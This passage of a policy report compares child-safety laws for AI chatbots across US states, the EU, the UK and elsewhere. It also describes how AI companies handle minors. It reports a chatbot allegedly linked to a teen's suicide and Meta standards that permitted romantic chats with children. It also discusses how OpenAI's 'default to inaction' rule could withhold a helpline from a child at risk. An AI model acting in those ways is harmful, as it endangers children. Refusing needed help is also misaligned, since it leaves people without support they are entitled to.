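| Emotional talk | No romance; no encouraging emotional reliance | No flattery, personal opinions or unprompted questions about feelings | GUARD: no companions for minors | China's draft: guardian's consent for companionship |
| Earlier conversations | Off by default, except for safety | No personal or health details from over 12 hours ago or an earlier session | CHATBOT: parent sets the limit | GDPR: only as long as the purpose requires |

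### Does any pair conflict?

These laws mostly apply according to where the user is, so a child is seldom subject to the laws of two states or countries at once. New York's law does not apply to users physically outside the state, and California's covers chatbots available "to a user in the state". A girl who flies from Los Angeles to New York normally moves from one set of rules to the other. (Whether a government can enforce its rules against a company abroad is a separate matter.) The table is therefore hypothetical and shows what would happen if both laws in each pair applied to the same child.

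| Pair | Where they differ | Direct conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 and Adam's Law | The second replaces the first's rules for minors | No |
| California and New York | Use of earlier messages; power of parents to change settings | No, though the fit is awkward |
| New York's 2025 and 2026 laws | One requires detection of suicidal thoughts, the other limits use of earlier messages | Probably not |
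| GUARD and CHATBOT bills | A ban against parental consent | No; the ban would cover companions and consent the rest |
| Either bill and state law | Stricter state rules would mostly survive | No |
| GDPR and Italian law | Consent for data against consent to use AI | No; the company can ask for both |
| GDPR and Adam's Law | Erasing data against keeping it | Possibly, if the child moves |
| UK, Australian or Brazilian law and any US law | Different standards of age check | No; one good check can satisfy both |
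| China's draft and any other | Compulsory contact with a guardian | No; none of the others forbids it in an emergency |

The GDPR and Adam's Law are the two laws most likely to conflict. Suppose a girl in California seriously harms herself, then moves to Dublin and asks the company to erase her account. Adam's Law requires the company to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and forbids it from deleting the account during that time. EU law generally gives her a right to erasure, and its exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law. The company would probably rely instead on the exception for data it needs to defend legal claims.

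### A goodbye letter in two states

A 15-year-old girl has linked her account to her mother's. On Monday she tells the assistant that she has felt hopeless for weeks and has given away her guitar. On Wednesday, in a new chat, she asks for help with a goodbye letter to her sister. Either message alone could be innocent, since her sister may be leaving for university, but together they suggest that she may be planning suicide.

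If she is in California, the company can read the two messages together. Adam's Law requires memory to be off by default, but it doesn't count information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" as memory. If the company then finds a credible and imminent threat, it must alert her mother or connect her to a crisis line.

In New York, the assistant may not "use" information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal matters that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. Monday's message is more than 12 hours old and came from a previous session, so the assistant may not use it, and the statute contains no exception for safety. The statute also doesn't define a session, so a teenager who closes a chat and opens another five minutes later may have started a new one.

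Most items on New York's list forbid the assistant to "generate outputs" of some kind, but this one forbids "use", which a strict reader could take to include software that scans old messages in the background. Storing a risk score on Monday would not avoid the problem, because the score is also information about her mental health.

The company can argue that the list describes features of a companion. The list includes a catch-all for any other feature that "simulates companionship", and a safety filter that never shapes a reply doesn't do that. The new law also leaves the state's 2025 statute in force. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) explains that this statute requires companions to have protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts. The company's reading is the more sensible one, because the legislature can hardly have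 wanted to withhold information from the detection systems it had just required. But a company could obey the 2025 statute by checking only new messages, and it may not want to risk a fine by testing this reading in court.

Even on the strict reading, the company can obey both states' laws. It can assess Monday's message on Monday and act then if the danger is already clear. On Wednesday, the assistant can ask whether she is thinking of killing herself. This is a question about feelings, but a request for a goodbye letter surely prompts it. If she says yes, the company has new information it may use in either state. The direct crisis line that California accepts is also lawful in New York.

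So the texts can be reconciled, but in a way that leaves the girl in New York less protected. If she says that the letter is a joke, the company may have to ignore what she wrote on Monday. The state attorney general could remove most of the doubt by issuing a rule under the new law that paragraph (f) does not cover efforts to prevent serious harm. An amendment by the legislature would be safer. Better memory alone would not be enough, since tests have found that ChatGPT's parental alerts often fail to arrive.

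California's duty to keep records is easier to reconcile with New York's law. The New York statute restricts the use of information but not its storage, so a company may keep a record that its assistant never uses. Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the statute, described it more broadly, saying that chatbots would no longer be able to "keep sensitive information" about minors' health, according to AFP's *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026).

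The 12-hour rule affects more than conversations about suicide. If the girl in Message 2 tells an assistant in New York on Monday that her father hit her with a belt, and on Wednesday asks how to cope with a bad school report, the assistant may not use what she said on Monday. It could suggest that she talk to her father. An assistant for minors there should ask whether a child feels safe talking to her parents before suggesting it.

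### Applying the strictest rule everywhere

Companies often deal with differing state laws by writing one policy that satisfies the most demanding state. This saves them the expense of many versions and the work of finding out where each child is. Another Mondaq article credits this practice with turning California's children's privacy rules into national standards, and expresses hope that one strong state law on AI could do the same.

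If the policy were extended to every law and bill described here, the assistant would check every user's age and require a parent's consent for anyone under 18. It would stop after an hour, forget personal details overnight and never offer an opinion. The boy in Message 4, who has lost his faith, could use it only if his father agreed. A 15-year-old in Stockholm, where no law requires parental consent at that age, would need her mother's permission to ask about contraception.

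A company can avoid most of these rules by excluding minors. In California, an operator that excludes them only has to check users' ages and publish how it checks. Character.ai, which runs chatbots that play characters, removed open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025. Excluding minors may be right for a product built around romance, but excluding them from general-purpose assistants would also take away homework help and health information. The Business Council of New York State warns in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that poorer students who use AI in place of a private tutor would lose the most. The council represents businesses that the law would burden, but its concern is valid if companies do withdraw their products.

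Strict age assurance also means collecting data from adults, because a company cannot identify minors without checking everyone. New York limits this intrusion by requiring companies to offer at least one method that either needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the data after the check. In California, the device sends only an age bracket, but that bracket describes whoever set up the device. Many children use a shared family tablet, which may send a parent's age bracket instead of theirs.

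Strict rules can also push children elsewhere. CSMaP reports that after age checks began for pornography in Louisiana and other states, some users turned to VPNs and others to sites that ignored the law. Non-compliant sites gained British visitors in the month after the UK's checks began. A teenager who finds ChatGPT too restricted could download an open model with no safeguards. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that legislators are copying age checks and bans that already failed on social media, and favors better parental controls. But parental controls protect only children whose parents use them, while Adam's Law at least sets safe defaults for the others.

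The policy also works only if someone can say which rule is strictest. New York's 12-hour limit is stricter on privacy, while California's safety exception lets a company detect danger over a longer period. The CHATBOT Act would let a parent read everything, but the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child opposes routine surveillance of that kind. Keeping a suicidal child's messages for three years preserves evidence but leaves the child at risk of a leak. In each case, the company has to decide which danger matters more before it can call one rule stricter.

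A more workable design would have a common core and a few local settings. Everywhere, the assistant would refer users in crisis to help, keep sexual content from minors, never claim to be human and never encourage hiding things from trusted adults. Memory, parental consent and time limits would follow the child's location. A company that cannot tell where a child is could use the cautious setting for each, as long as the cautious memory setting doesn't disable the assistant's safety checks.

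### Is chatbot output protected speech?

American courts could still strike down parts of these laws. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, but it is unclear how far that protection extends to words a model generates.

The best-known ruling came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used a Character.ai chatbot. Character Technologies and Google asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, partly on the grounds that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025, saying she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, though she let the company argue that its users have a right to receive it. The Mondaq article on state laws overstates the decision when it says she ruled that AI-generated language has no First Amendment protection. Nhando reports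 that Garcia agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review the decision in her case.

Those who want chatbot output protected as speech argue that the people who train a model choose how it behaves, and that readers have a right to information whoever or whatever wrote it. Opponents answer that nobody at the company intends any particular sentence, and that a chatbot that talks a child into suicide is a defective product. A court could accept part of each argument by protecting the user's right to ask about religion without giving the company a right to have its chatbot flirt with a 14-year-old.

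Two Supreme Court decisions suggest how a challenge might go. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because children have free speech rights too. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors, so it gives less support to a law requiring an age check before an assistant may comment on a poem.

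If courts treat the output as speech, New York's bans on opinions and flattery are the most vulnerable to challenge, since they depend on what the assistant says. *Chiles v. Salazar* would make it harder for the state to defend them as rules about conduct. Limits on notifications and session length look safer, because they apply whatever the conversation is about.

If courts decide that an assistant's output is not speech, child-safety laws become easier to defend, but so do laws that many supporters of child-safety laws would oppose. Texas could forbid assistants from telling minors how social transition works, much as Hungary's 2021 law does, and California could forbid them from explaining the case against it. The companies would then have to rely on their users' right to receive information. Conway let Character Technologies raise that right but never made a final ruling on it.

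## Which country's law applies when the company and the child are in different places?

Most of the new chatbot laws apply according to where the user is, but the company is usually somewhere else. When a girl in Leeds writes to an assistant run from San Francisco, three separate questions arise. The first is who has jurisdiction, the power to regulate the company or judge a case against it. The second is which country's law decides the case. This is called the applicable law, and it may differ from the law of the court hearing the case. The third is whether anyone can enforce the result.

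### Who may regulate or judge a foreign company?

Countries usually claim power over a foreign company because it has an office there, offers its service to people there, or causes effects there. Article 3 of the GDPR first covers companies that handle personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the handling takes place. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all have Irish subsidiaries.

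A company with no European office comes under the GDPR if it offers goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU, or monitors their behaviour there. To decide whether a company is offering them something, regulators look for signs that it wanted users in the EU, such as prices in euros or a Swedish version of the app. A website that can be opened there is not enough on its own. The person's nationality doesn't matter, so a Malaysian exchange student in Uppsala has the same protection as her Swedish classmates.

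The UK's Online Safety Act reaches further. It covers a service of a type it regulates if the service has a significant number of British users or treats them as a target market. Even if the company has not sought British customers, the Act also applies if people in the UK can use the service and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

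American courts apply their own version of the offering test to foreigners. Bloomberg Law's *Dish Fails to Establish US Ties to UK Streamer’s Alleged Piracy* (2026) describes a copyright suit in California against a service based in Wales. The judge found that the service had not directed its activities at the United States, where only two people had subscribed, both briefly.

### Whose law decides?

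Regulators apply their own country's law, so Ofcom applies British law to any service it has power over. In private disputes, a court may have to apply foreign law. Suppose an assistant gives a boy in Sweden dangerous advice and his parents sue the company over his injuries. Under EU rules, a Swedish court would normally apply the law of the country where he was hurt. If the court treated the assistant as a defective product, it would look first to the law of the country where the boy habitually lives, provided the company marketed the product there. A Californian court hearing the same claim would weigh the interests of Sweden and California and could apply either law.

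A separate treaty, the 1996 Hague Convention on the protection of children, covers disputes about parents. Irish Statute Book's *Protection of Children (Hague Convention) Act, 2000* (2000) reproduces the English text. Under Article 5, the courts and authorities of the child's habitual residence have jurisdiction to protect the child. If the child moves to another member country and settles there, jurisdiction passes to that country. In an emergency, Article 11 lets the authorities of any member country take the necessary measures if the child is there. Those measures lapse once the home authorities have acted.

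Under Articles 15 to 17, authorities generally apply their own law, though in exceptional cases they may take account of another country's law if the child's protection requires it. The law of the child's habitual residence determines who has parental responsibility without a court order. A parent who has that responsibility keeps it when the child moves abroad, but the law of the child's new home then governs how the parent may use it. These rules apply even when they point to the law of a country outside the treaty.

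A handbook by HCCH, the Hague organisation behind the treaty, gives the example of a teenager who damages a train while at a summer camp abroad. The law of the camp's country makes anyone with parental responsibility pay for the damage. The law of the teenager's home country decides who has that responsibility, and it includes his stepmother because she and his father signed a formal agreement. She therefore has to pay, even if the camp's country would not have recognised her as a parent under its own law.

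Article 22 lets a court refuse to apply a foreign law that is "manifestly contrary to public policy", but the court must take the child's best interests into account. If a family from a country that permits beatings were staying in Sweden, a Swedish court could presumably refuse to treat a beating as a lawful use of parental authority.

HCCH's *Status table* lists 54 parties to the treaty, including Sweden and the United Kingdom but not Malaysia. The United States signed it on 22 October 2010, and a US government editorial published by VOA at the time presented it mainly as a way to have custody and visiting orders recognised abroad. But the United States has not ratified the treaty, so Texas is not bound by it. Texas's own statute normally leaves custody to the courts of the place where the child has lived with a parent for the past six months, and for this purpose it generally treats a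 foreign country like another American state.

The Hague Convention governs courts, child-protection authorities and families. It does not govern what a company's product says to a child, so a company that ignored it when writing an assistant's rules would not breach it. It also excludes several matters that children ask assistants about, including a child's name, and therefore part of Message 3, and general public measures on health and education, such as compulsory vaccination. It does cover a decision about one child's operation.

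A company can still borrow its method. The treaty uses the child's home to settle the lasting question of who has authority, and the child's physical location to settle who must act in an emergency. An assistant could make the same distinction by explaining parental authority under the law of the child's home while giving the emergency number for wherever the child is now. (Whether the law of a child's home deserves that role is a moral question, which the treaty doesn't answer for a company.)

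Habitual residence would be a hard test for an assistant to apply, because it depends on the facts of each case. The treaty doesn't define it, and a judge may need school records and witnesses to establish it. According to HCCH's handbook, it may be impossible to establish for a child who moves often between countries, or one who is alone and has no papers. The country where the child is then has jurisdiction. An assistant that doesn't know where a child lives could use the same fallback, as long as it tells the child which country's law it is describing.

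### Can one country's order apply everywhere?

Even a court with clear power over a company has to decide which countries its order should apply in. Judges have argued about this for about 25 years, mostly in cases about websites and social media.

In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site, after two anti-racist groups sued. Yahoo said it could not tell which users were French. Experts advised the court that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their internet connections, and perhaps 90% if it also asked people to declare their nationality. The court accepted this as sufficient and threatened a penalty of 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo soon removed most such items from its auctions, though it denied that the order was the reason. It also asked the American courts to declare the order unenforceable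 and won at first, but in 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed the case without a majority on the free speech question. An AI company should expect courts to require it to act on location data even when the data is imperfect.

France's data protection authority, CNIL, later tried to enforce the "right to be forgotten" worldwide. Google had removed certain search results about people who invoked the right, but only from its European sites. CNIL ordered Google to remove them from every version of its search engine and fined it €100,000 in 2016. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law requires removal across the EU, together with measures that at least seriously discourage users there from finding the results on Google's non-EU sites, but does not require removal worldwide. France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2020. However, the EU court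 did not rule out worldwide orders under member states' national law.

Nine days after *Google v. CNIL*, the EU's top court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*. A Facebook user had called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, a "corrupt oaf" and a traitor. An Austrian court ordered Facebook to remove the insults, and the company blocked the post only in Austria. The EU court held that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering the worldwide removal of a post, and of others with equivalent wording, provided the order respects international law. Free speech groups criticised the ruling because one country's idea of an insult could determine what people read in all the others. Its defenders point out that a block in one country does little for someone who is known in several.

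Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, went to court in April 2024 over videos of a bishop being stabbed in a Sydney church. X had blocked the posts in Australia, but Australians using a VPN could still see them, so the Commissioner wanted X to hide them from everyone. A judge granted a temporary order. Three weeks later Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend it. He accepted that the Australian block was imperfect, but thought it unreasonable to decide what people in every other country could watch. The Commissioner dropped the case in June.

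Regulators have less reason to seek worldwide orders against an assistant than against a social network. People everywhere can open the same post on X, but an assistant writes each reply for one user, so a company can change its answers in Australia without changing those in Canada. However, if a regulator made a company retrain a model to stop discussing some subject, and the company used that model everywhere, the change would affect children in every country.

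### Ofcom and 4chan

Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* explains that the Online Safety Act protects people in the UK and doesn't require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere can see. Ofcom's difficulty is enforcing the Act against 4chan, an American message board that hosts pornography.

Ofcom has argued that 4chan has 1.4 million British users a month and mentions them to advertisers, according to commentary on Mondaq. Ofcom fined the site £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring requests for information. In March 2026 it fined the site another £520,000, including £450,000 for having no age checks. 4chan has no office, staff or servers in Britain, and its lawyer, Preston Byrne, responded to the larger fine with a cartoon of a giant hamster (City AM's *4Chan ridicules Ofcom after UK regulator issues £500K fine*).

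4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington, DC. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) explains that Ofcom, as an arm of a foreign government, is generally immune from suit in American courts. The forums argued that the exception for commercial activity applied, but Contreras thought Ofcom was regulating, not trading. He wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*). He did not decide whether the fines violate the First Amendment or whether Ofcom could collect them.

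The judge did suggest what might happen if Ofcom tried. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes him as saying that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, "there will be a point" at which Ofcom would have to accept that it could not recover the money. Byrne calls this an admission of defeat, and on the fines it comes close to one. But Ofcom can still ask a British court to make internet providers block the site, or to make payment and advertising companies stop dealing with it.

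Ofcom's wider enforcement record is mixed. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes a report that companies had paid only two of eleven fines under the Act. Four of the sites had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. A site that blocks the UK escapes the fine, but it also stops showing pornography to most British children, which was the aim. Ofcom suspended its inquiry into Kiwi Farms after the forum blocked British users. The law firm Katten says some breaches of the Act are crimes, so a manager who ignores Ofcom from abroad may risk arrest on a trip to Britain.

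Large companies are in a much weaker position than 4chan to defy Ofcom, because they have British offices, bank accounts and advertisers. Meta, TikTok and X challenged Ofcom's demands for data on their content moderation as excessive, and lost in London's High Court on 30 October (The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*). The most serious breaches can cost a company 10% of its worldwide turnover. The leading AI companies resemble Meta far more than 4chan.

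Companies can also face enforcement in countries where they have no office. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, which then had no establishment in the EU, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because ChatGPT did not check ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes that included asking Italian users to confirm their age. OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian users, so it made these changes without an American court getting involved.

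The result may be strict rules for the best-known assistants and none for obscure ones. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, warned before Contreras's ruling that a win for 4chan could create such a two-tier internet. 4chan lost, but the gap still exists if Ofcom cannot collect fines from small foreign sites. Three people running a companion chatbot in another country could ignore Ofcom much as 4chan has.

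### Why the United States resists foreign speech rules

Contreras supported his remark about foreign judgments by citing a 1995 case in which a federal judge refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment. Congress made this a rule for defamation in the SPEECH Act of 2010. An American court may enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protects speech at least as much as American law does, or if the defendant would have lost under American law too.

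Byrne argues that 4chan operates only in the United States, breaks no law there, and has no more reason to obey Ofcom than a British newspaper has to obey a foreign censor. On this view, a Briton who opens 4chan is visiting America, and a government that dislikes this can block the site and answer to its own voters. Ofcom compares online services to toys. No company may sell unsafe toys to British children, wherever the toys are made.

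The toy comparison is more convincing for an assistant that charges British families a monthly fee than for a forum that only lets them in. American states also follow Ofcom's reasoning in their own laws. A company in London could not escape California's chatbot law by saying that its servers are in England. But the American objection is about free speech as well as geography. Many Americans believe that a government should not decide what lawful speech adults may read anonymously, and an age check burdens adults whichever government orders it.

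Some members of Congress want to go beyond refusing enforcement. The GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills would remove foreign regulators' immunity in such cases and let Americans sue them over their orders, according to Byrne, who is campaigning for the GRANITE bill. Ofcom would then lose the immunity that won it the 4chan case. Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them. Byrne counts about 200 American platforms that have received orders from Ofcom and says only four have refused, all of them his clients. If that is right, most companies would rather comply, negotiate or leave than refuse.

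### What the terms of service settle

Nearly every assistant has terms of service, which usually name the law that governs the contract and the courts that will hear disputes. A contract binds only those who make it, so a company can't settle everything by choosing California law. Ofcom, a Texas prosecutor and the Swedish social services, for example, are not parties to OpenAI's terms.

A choice-of-law clause has limits even between the company and its customer. Under EU law, if a business directs its services to a consumer's country, the clause cannot remove the mandatory protections that consumers have there. In *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada let a woman in British Columbia bring a privacy claim at home, although Facebook's terms required all disputes to be heard in California.

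Such clauses are even weaker when the user is a minor. In most American states a minor can cancel a contract, and in many countries a child needs a parent's consent to make one. But companies sometimes win, as in *E.K.D. v. Facebook* (2012), where a federal judge in Illinois held minors to Facebook's choice of California courts because they could not keep using the service while rejecting its terms. A clause may therefore determine where a family sues, but an assistant can't use it to work out whether a 15-year-old needs her mother's permission to see a doctor.

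### A Swedish girl in Texas with a Malaysian account

Suppose a 15-year-old girl lives in Sweden with her mother. Her father lives in Malaysia, where he opened an account with an American company's AI assistant in his own name. He gave her the password, and she writes to the assistant while spending two weeks in Texas with a friend's family.

| Matter | Law that applies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Who has parental authority over her | Swedish | She habitually lives there, and Texas would also normally leave custody to the Swedish courts |
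| Protection if someone hurts her this week | Texan | She is there, and its courts can act temporarily in an emergency |
| Whether a clinic in Texas needs a parent's consent | Texan | The rule binds the clinic |
| Rules on what chatbots may do with minors | Any that Texas has; not California's or New York's | These laws follow the user's location |
| What the company does with her messages | Possibly the GDPR | She is outside the EU, so it depends mainly on whether a European office's activities are involved |
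| The contract for the account | The law named in the terms, subject to consumer protection | The father made the contract, not the girl |

In a Swedish court, the father's authority over his daughter depends on Swedish law, or on rights he acquired while she lived in another country. He gains no rights by living in Malaysia or paying for the account. But Malaysia is not party to the Hague Convention, so a Malaysian court might rule differently if he brought a case there.

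The GDPR row shows that a child can lose a protection by travelling. While she was in Stockholm, the company was probably offering her a service in the EU, or at least monitoring her behaviour there, and either would bring it under the GDPR. Neither ground clearly covers the new messages she writes on holiday in Texas, though the messages she wrote in Sweden are still protected.

The company sees almost none of this. Her internet connection suggests Texas, the payment card suggests Malaysia, and the account belongs to a 47-year-old man. If she writes in Swedish, she may live in Sweden, but many people in Finland and Minnesota speak Swedish too. The software would apply Malaysian law if it relied on the account's country and Texas law if it relied on her connection. Either way, it would probably treat her as an adult, so it would not apply protections for minors or send a parental alert.

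The assistant can learn more by asking where she lives and where she is now, since the answer may depend on both. If she asks whether she can get the contraceptive pill without her mother knowing, it can tell her that a clinic in Texas will normally need a parent's consent, but a youth clinic at home in Sweden will usually see her in confidence. If she asks whether her mother can make her go to worship after the holiday, Swedish law is what matters. If she writes that her friend's father has hurt her, the assistant should tell her to call 911 before asking about Sweden.

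It should also ask whether anyone else uses the account. Her father can open it in Malaysia and read everything she has written, regardless of her privacy rights under Swedish, Texan or European law.

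## What do AI companies do now when national laws differ?

The law only partly settles how a company should treat the Swedish girl in Texas, so the company has to decide the rest through its own rules. OpenAI lets each country change some things about ChatGPT within fixed limits. Anthropic bars minors from its own Claude app everywhere. Google and Meta vary who can use their assistants by country, and Meta has sometimes kept a product out of a country.

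### What OpenAI lets a country change

Governments have told OpenAI that they want AI adapted to their countries, not just translated. OpenAI responded with a policy on localisation, which means changing an assistant's behaviour to fit a country's language, law or customs. Under the policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026), a local version may use the local language and accent, respect local law and reflect "cultural norms and values". One pilot is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows local curricula and teaching methods.

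OpenAI applies three "red-line" principles to every version. It will not let its models enable severe harms such as acts of violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. The October 2025 version of its rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), also names child abuse among these harms. OpenAI will not let anyone use its models to manipulate people, exclude groups or discourage participation in civic life. It also commits to protecting users' privacy. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the newest version of the spec, dated 29 October 2026, with the previous one and found the red lines unchanged.

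These principles would presumably stop OpenAI from building a version that reports Muslim boys to the religious authorities for losing their faith, although a government might call that law enforcement. They do little to settle ordinary disagreements about families, because hardly anyone would call it a severe harm to tell a Texan father that his state allows smacking.

OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Users must have easy access to trustworthy information critical to their safety. Localisation may affect language or tone, but OpenAI says it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, each reply must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also identify anything it has added.

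Suppose OpenAI decides that Hungary's 2021 law applies, and a 15-year-old in Budapest asks how German teenagers change their legal sex. ChatGPT would withhold the explanation and tell her that Hungarian law restricts what it can say to minors about this. She would still learn that an answer exists, and a Hungarian official could object that the notice draws her attention to what the law is meant to keep from her.

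The October 2025 Model Spec lets localisation override only the weakest of OpenAI's rules, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February policy leaves out those words, but its promise to mark omissions made for legal reasons only makes sense if the exception still exists. The policy doesn't explain who decides that a law applies, or whether a minister's informal request counts as a legal requirement. It also doesn't cover cases where two countries' laws are both meant to protect the same child. The exception should cover only laws that bind the company, which would exclude Texas's parental-rights amendment.

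OpenAI has also changed its rule on illegal activity. In the first draft of its Model Spec, in 2024, it told the model not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". Read literally, that would have stopped ChatGPT from helping a Muslim boy in Kuala Lumpur think through whether to skip Friday prayers, because missing three in a row is an offence there. By 2025 OpenAI had narrowed the rule to illegal content and illegal actions by the assistant, which allows ChatGPT to discuss the boy's choice with him.

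OpenAI encourages organisations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the principles in its consumer promises, but does not require it. The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which is sold to institutions. An education ministry could therefore, within the red lines, have a school version leave out a subject without any notice. Nothing suggests that Estonia has done this. OpenAI points out that anyone can use the ordinary consumer product instead, but a pupil whose only device is a school laptop may not be able to.

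The October 2026 version goes further on culture. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model should adapt its style to the user's language and culture and follow relevant social norms, but still approach questions objectively. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it thinks they would like to hear it. A father who writes in Malay should therefore not get a religious answer about discipline just because of his language, though he can ask for one.

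### What OpenAI tells the model about teenagers

OpenAI's principles for users aged 13 to 17 contain four commitments, which OpenAI published in December 2025:

- Put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals.
- Encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help.
- Treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults.
- Be transparent by setting clear expectations.

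The commitments are the same for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, but a court applying the Convention's idea of evolving capacities would give the 17-year-old much more say.

OpenAI wants the model to take extra care with "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that the model should refuse to help conceal harm. When there is a credible risk, it should encourage the teenager to involve parents, guardians, or other trusted adults or professionals. Fox News' *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain* reports that protection takes priority over the teenager's autonomy in such cases, and that the limits still apply when a request is presented as fiction or education. In August 2026 OpenAI added that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

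A girl who wants to hide an eating disorder from her mother is clearly asking for help with an unsafe secret. The pupil in Message 3 is a harder case. Keeping quiet about a new name is not dangerous in itself, but a parent who believes social transition harms children would say the assistant was helping to conceal harm. OpenAI did not include gender or religion among the higher-risk areas it listed when it announced the principles, which suggests it wants the model to treat both as ordinary subjects.

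Violence by a parent is not on that list either, but the phrase "other trusted adults" lets the model refer the girl in Message 2 to a teacher or an aunt instead of her father.

But the Model Spec's rule for resolving conflicts could fail to protect the girl. When two rules at the highest level conflict, OpenAI tells the model to "default to inaction". That is sensible when software is about to delete somebody's files. But suppose a country banned assistants from sending children to confidential helplines, and OpenAI treated both that ban and the girl's safety as top-level rules. The model would then do nothing, and she wouldn't get the helpline number, just as the ban requires.

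### Anthropic's age limit and constitution

Anthropic's consumer terms set a minimum age of 18, or higher where local law requires it. Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* reports that users must enter a birthday showing they are adults. A single high limit means the company doesn't have to apply different ages of digital consent in Sweden, Spain and Germany, but a 14-year-old can enter a false birthday. Anthropic also lets operators build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards such as age checks and content filters.

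Claude therefore still talks to some children. Anthropic accepts this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. The constitution says that if there are explicit or implicit signs that a user is a minor, Claude should lean towards answers suitable for that age, but that it should not guess a user's age from inconclusive evidence. A question about algebra homework, for example, could come from a teacher, but someone who writes "I'm 14 and my dad hit me" is almost certainly a minor.

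The age limit gives that girl a reason to hide her age. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its software flags conversations in which users say they are under 18, and that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. If she tells the truth, she gets a more suitable reply but may lose her account. If Anthropic closes it before she has found help, a rule meant to protect children will have left her worse off. Anthropic could reduce that risk by showing a helpline number on the screen that announces the closure.

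The constitution treats law mainly as something for Claude to weigh. It lists the rule of law among many values, in no particular order, including privacy, personal autonomy and the safety of vulnerable groups. Anthropic also wants Claude's conscience to act as a backstop where the law would permit something terrible. Whatever an operator instructs, Claude should refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk, and tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. OpenAI promises more, because its notice about a legal omission must include the reason.

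Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. For families, the main difference is probably predictability. A lawyer in Kuala Lumpur can check whether ChatGPT marked an omission, as OpenAI promised it would. Relying on judgement may work better in an unusual case, such as a child who lives in one country and writes from another, but an outsider would find it harder to show that Claude judged wrongly.

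Anthropic does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough to let it report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. If the girl describes the belt, Claude can urge her to call for help, but people at Anthropic or the operator would have to decide whether to contact anyone.

### Google and Meta

Google sets the minimum age for managing one's own Google account country by country. In Germany it is 16, which is also the age of data consent there. Younger children need an account managed by a parent. In 2025 Google began opening its Gemini assistant to some of these children, and parents can turn it off. A 14-year-old in Germany can leave his church without his parents' agreement, but he needs a parent-managed account to sign in to Gemini.

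When a post on Facebook or Instagram breaks a country's law but not Meta's own rules, Meta can block it only in that country. For an AI assistant, Meta has to build the local rule into the system beforehand.

Outsiders can't always see the rules a company has built into its AI. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta standards that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passage. Parents in every country where the chatbots were available had been relying on rules they had never seen. In January 2026 Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide until it had a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant.

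Meta has also delayed or withdrawn products in some places. It postponed Meta AI in the European Union in June 2024, after the Irish data protection authority objected to its plans to train models on users' posts, and launched a limited version there in March 2025. In July 2024 it switched off its generative AI features in Brazil after a Brazilian regulator restricted similar training. Both disputes were mainly about training data rather than what an assistant may say to a child, but they left children as well as adults without the products.

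### Who gains and who loses

Companies have four broad strategies for dealing with different national laws.

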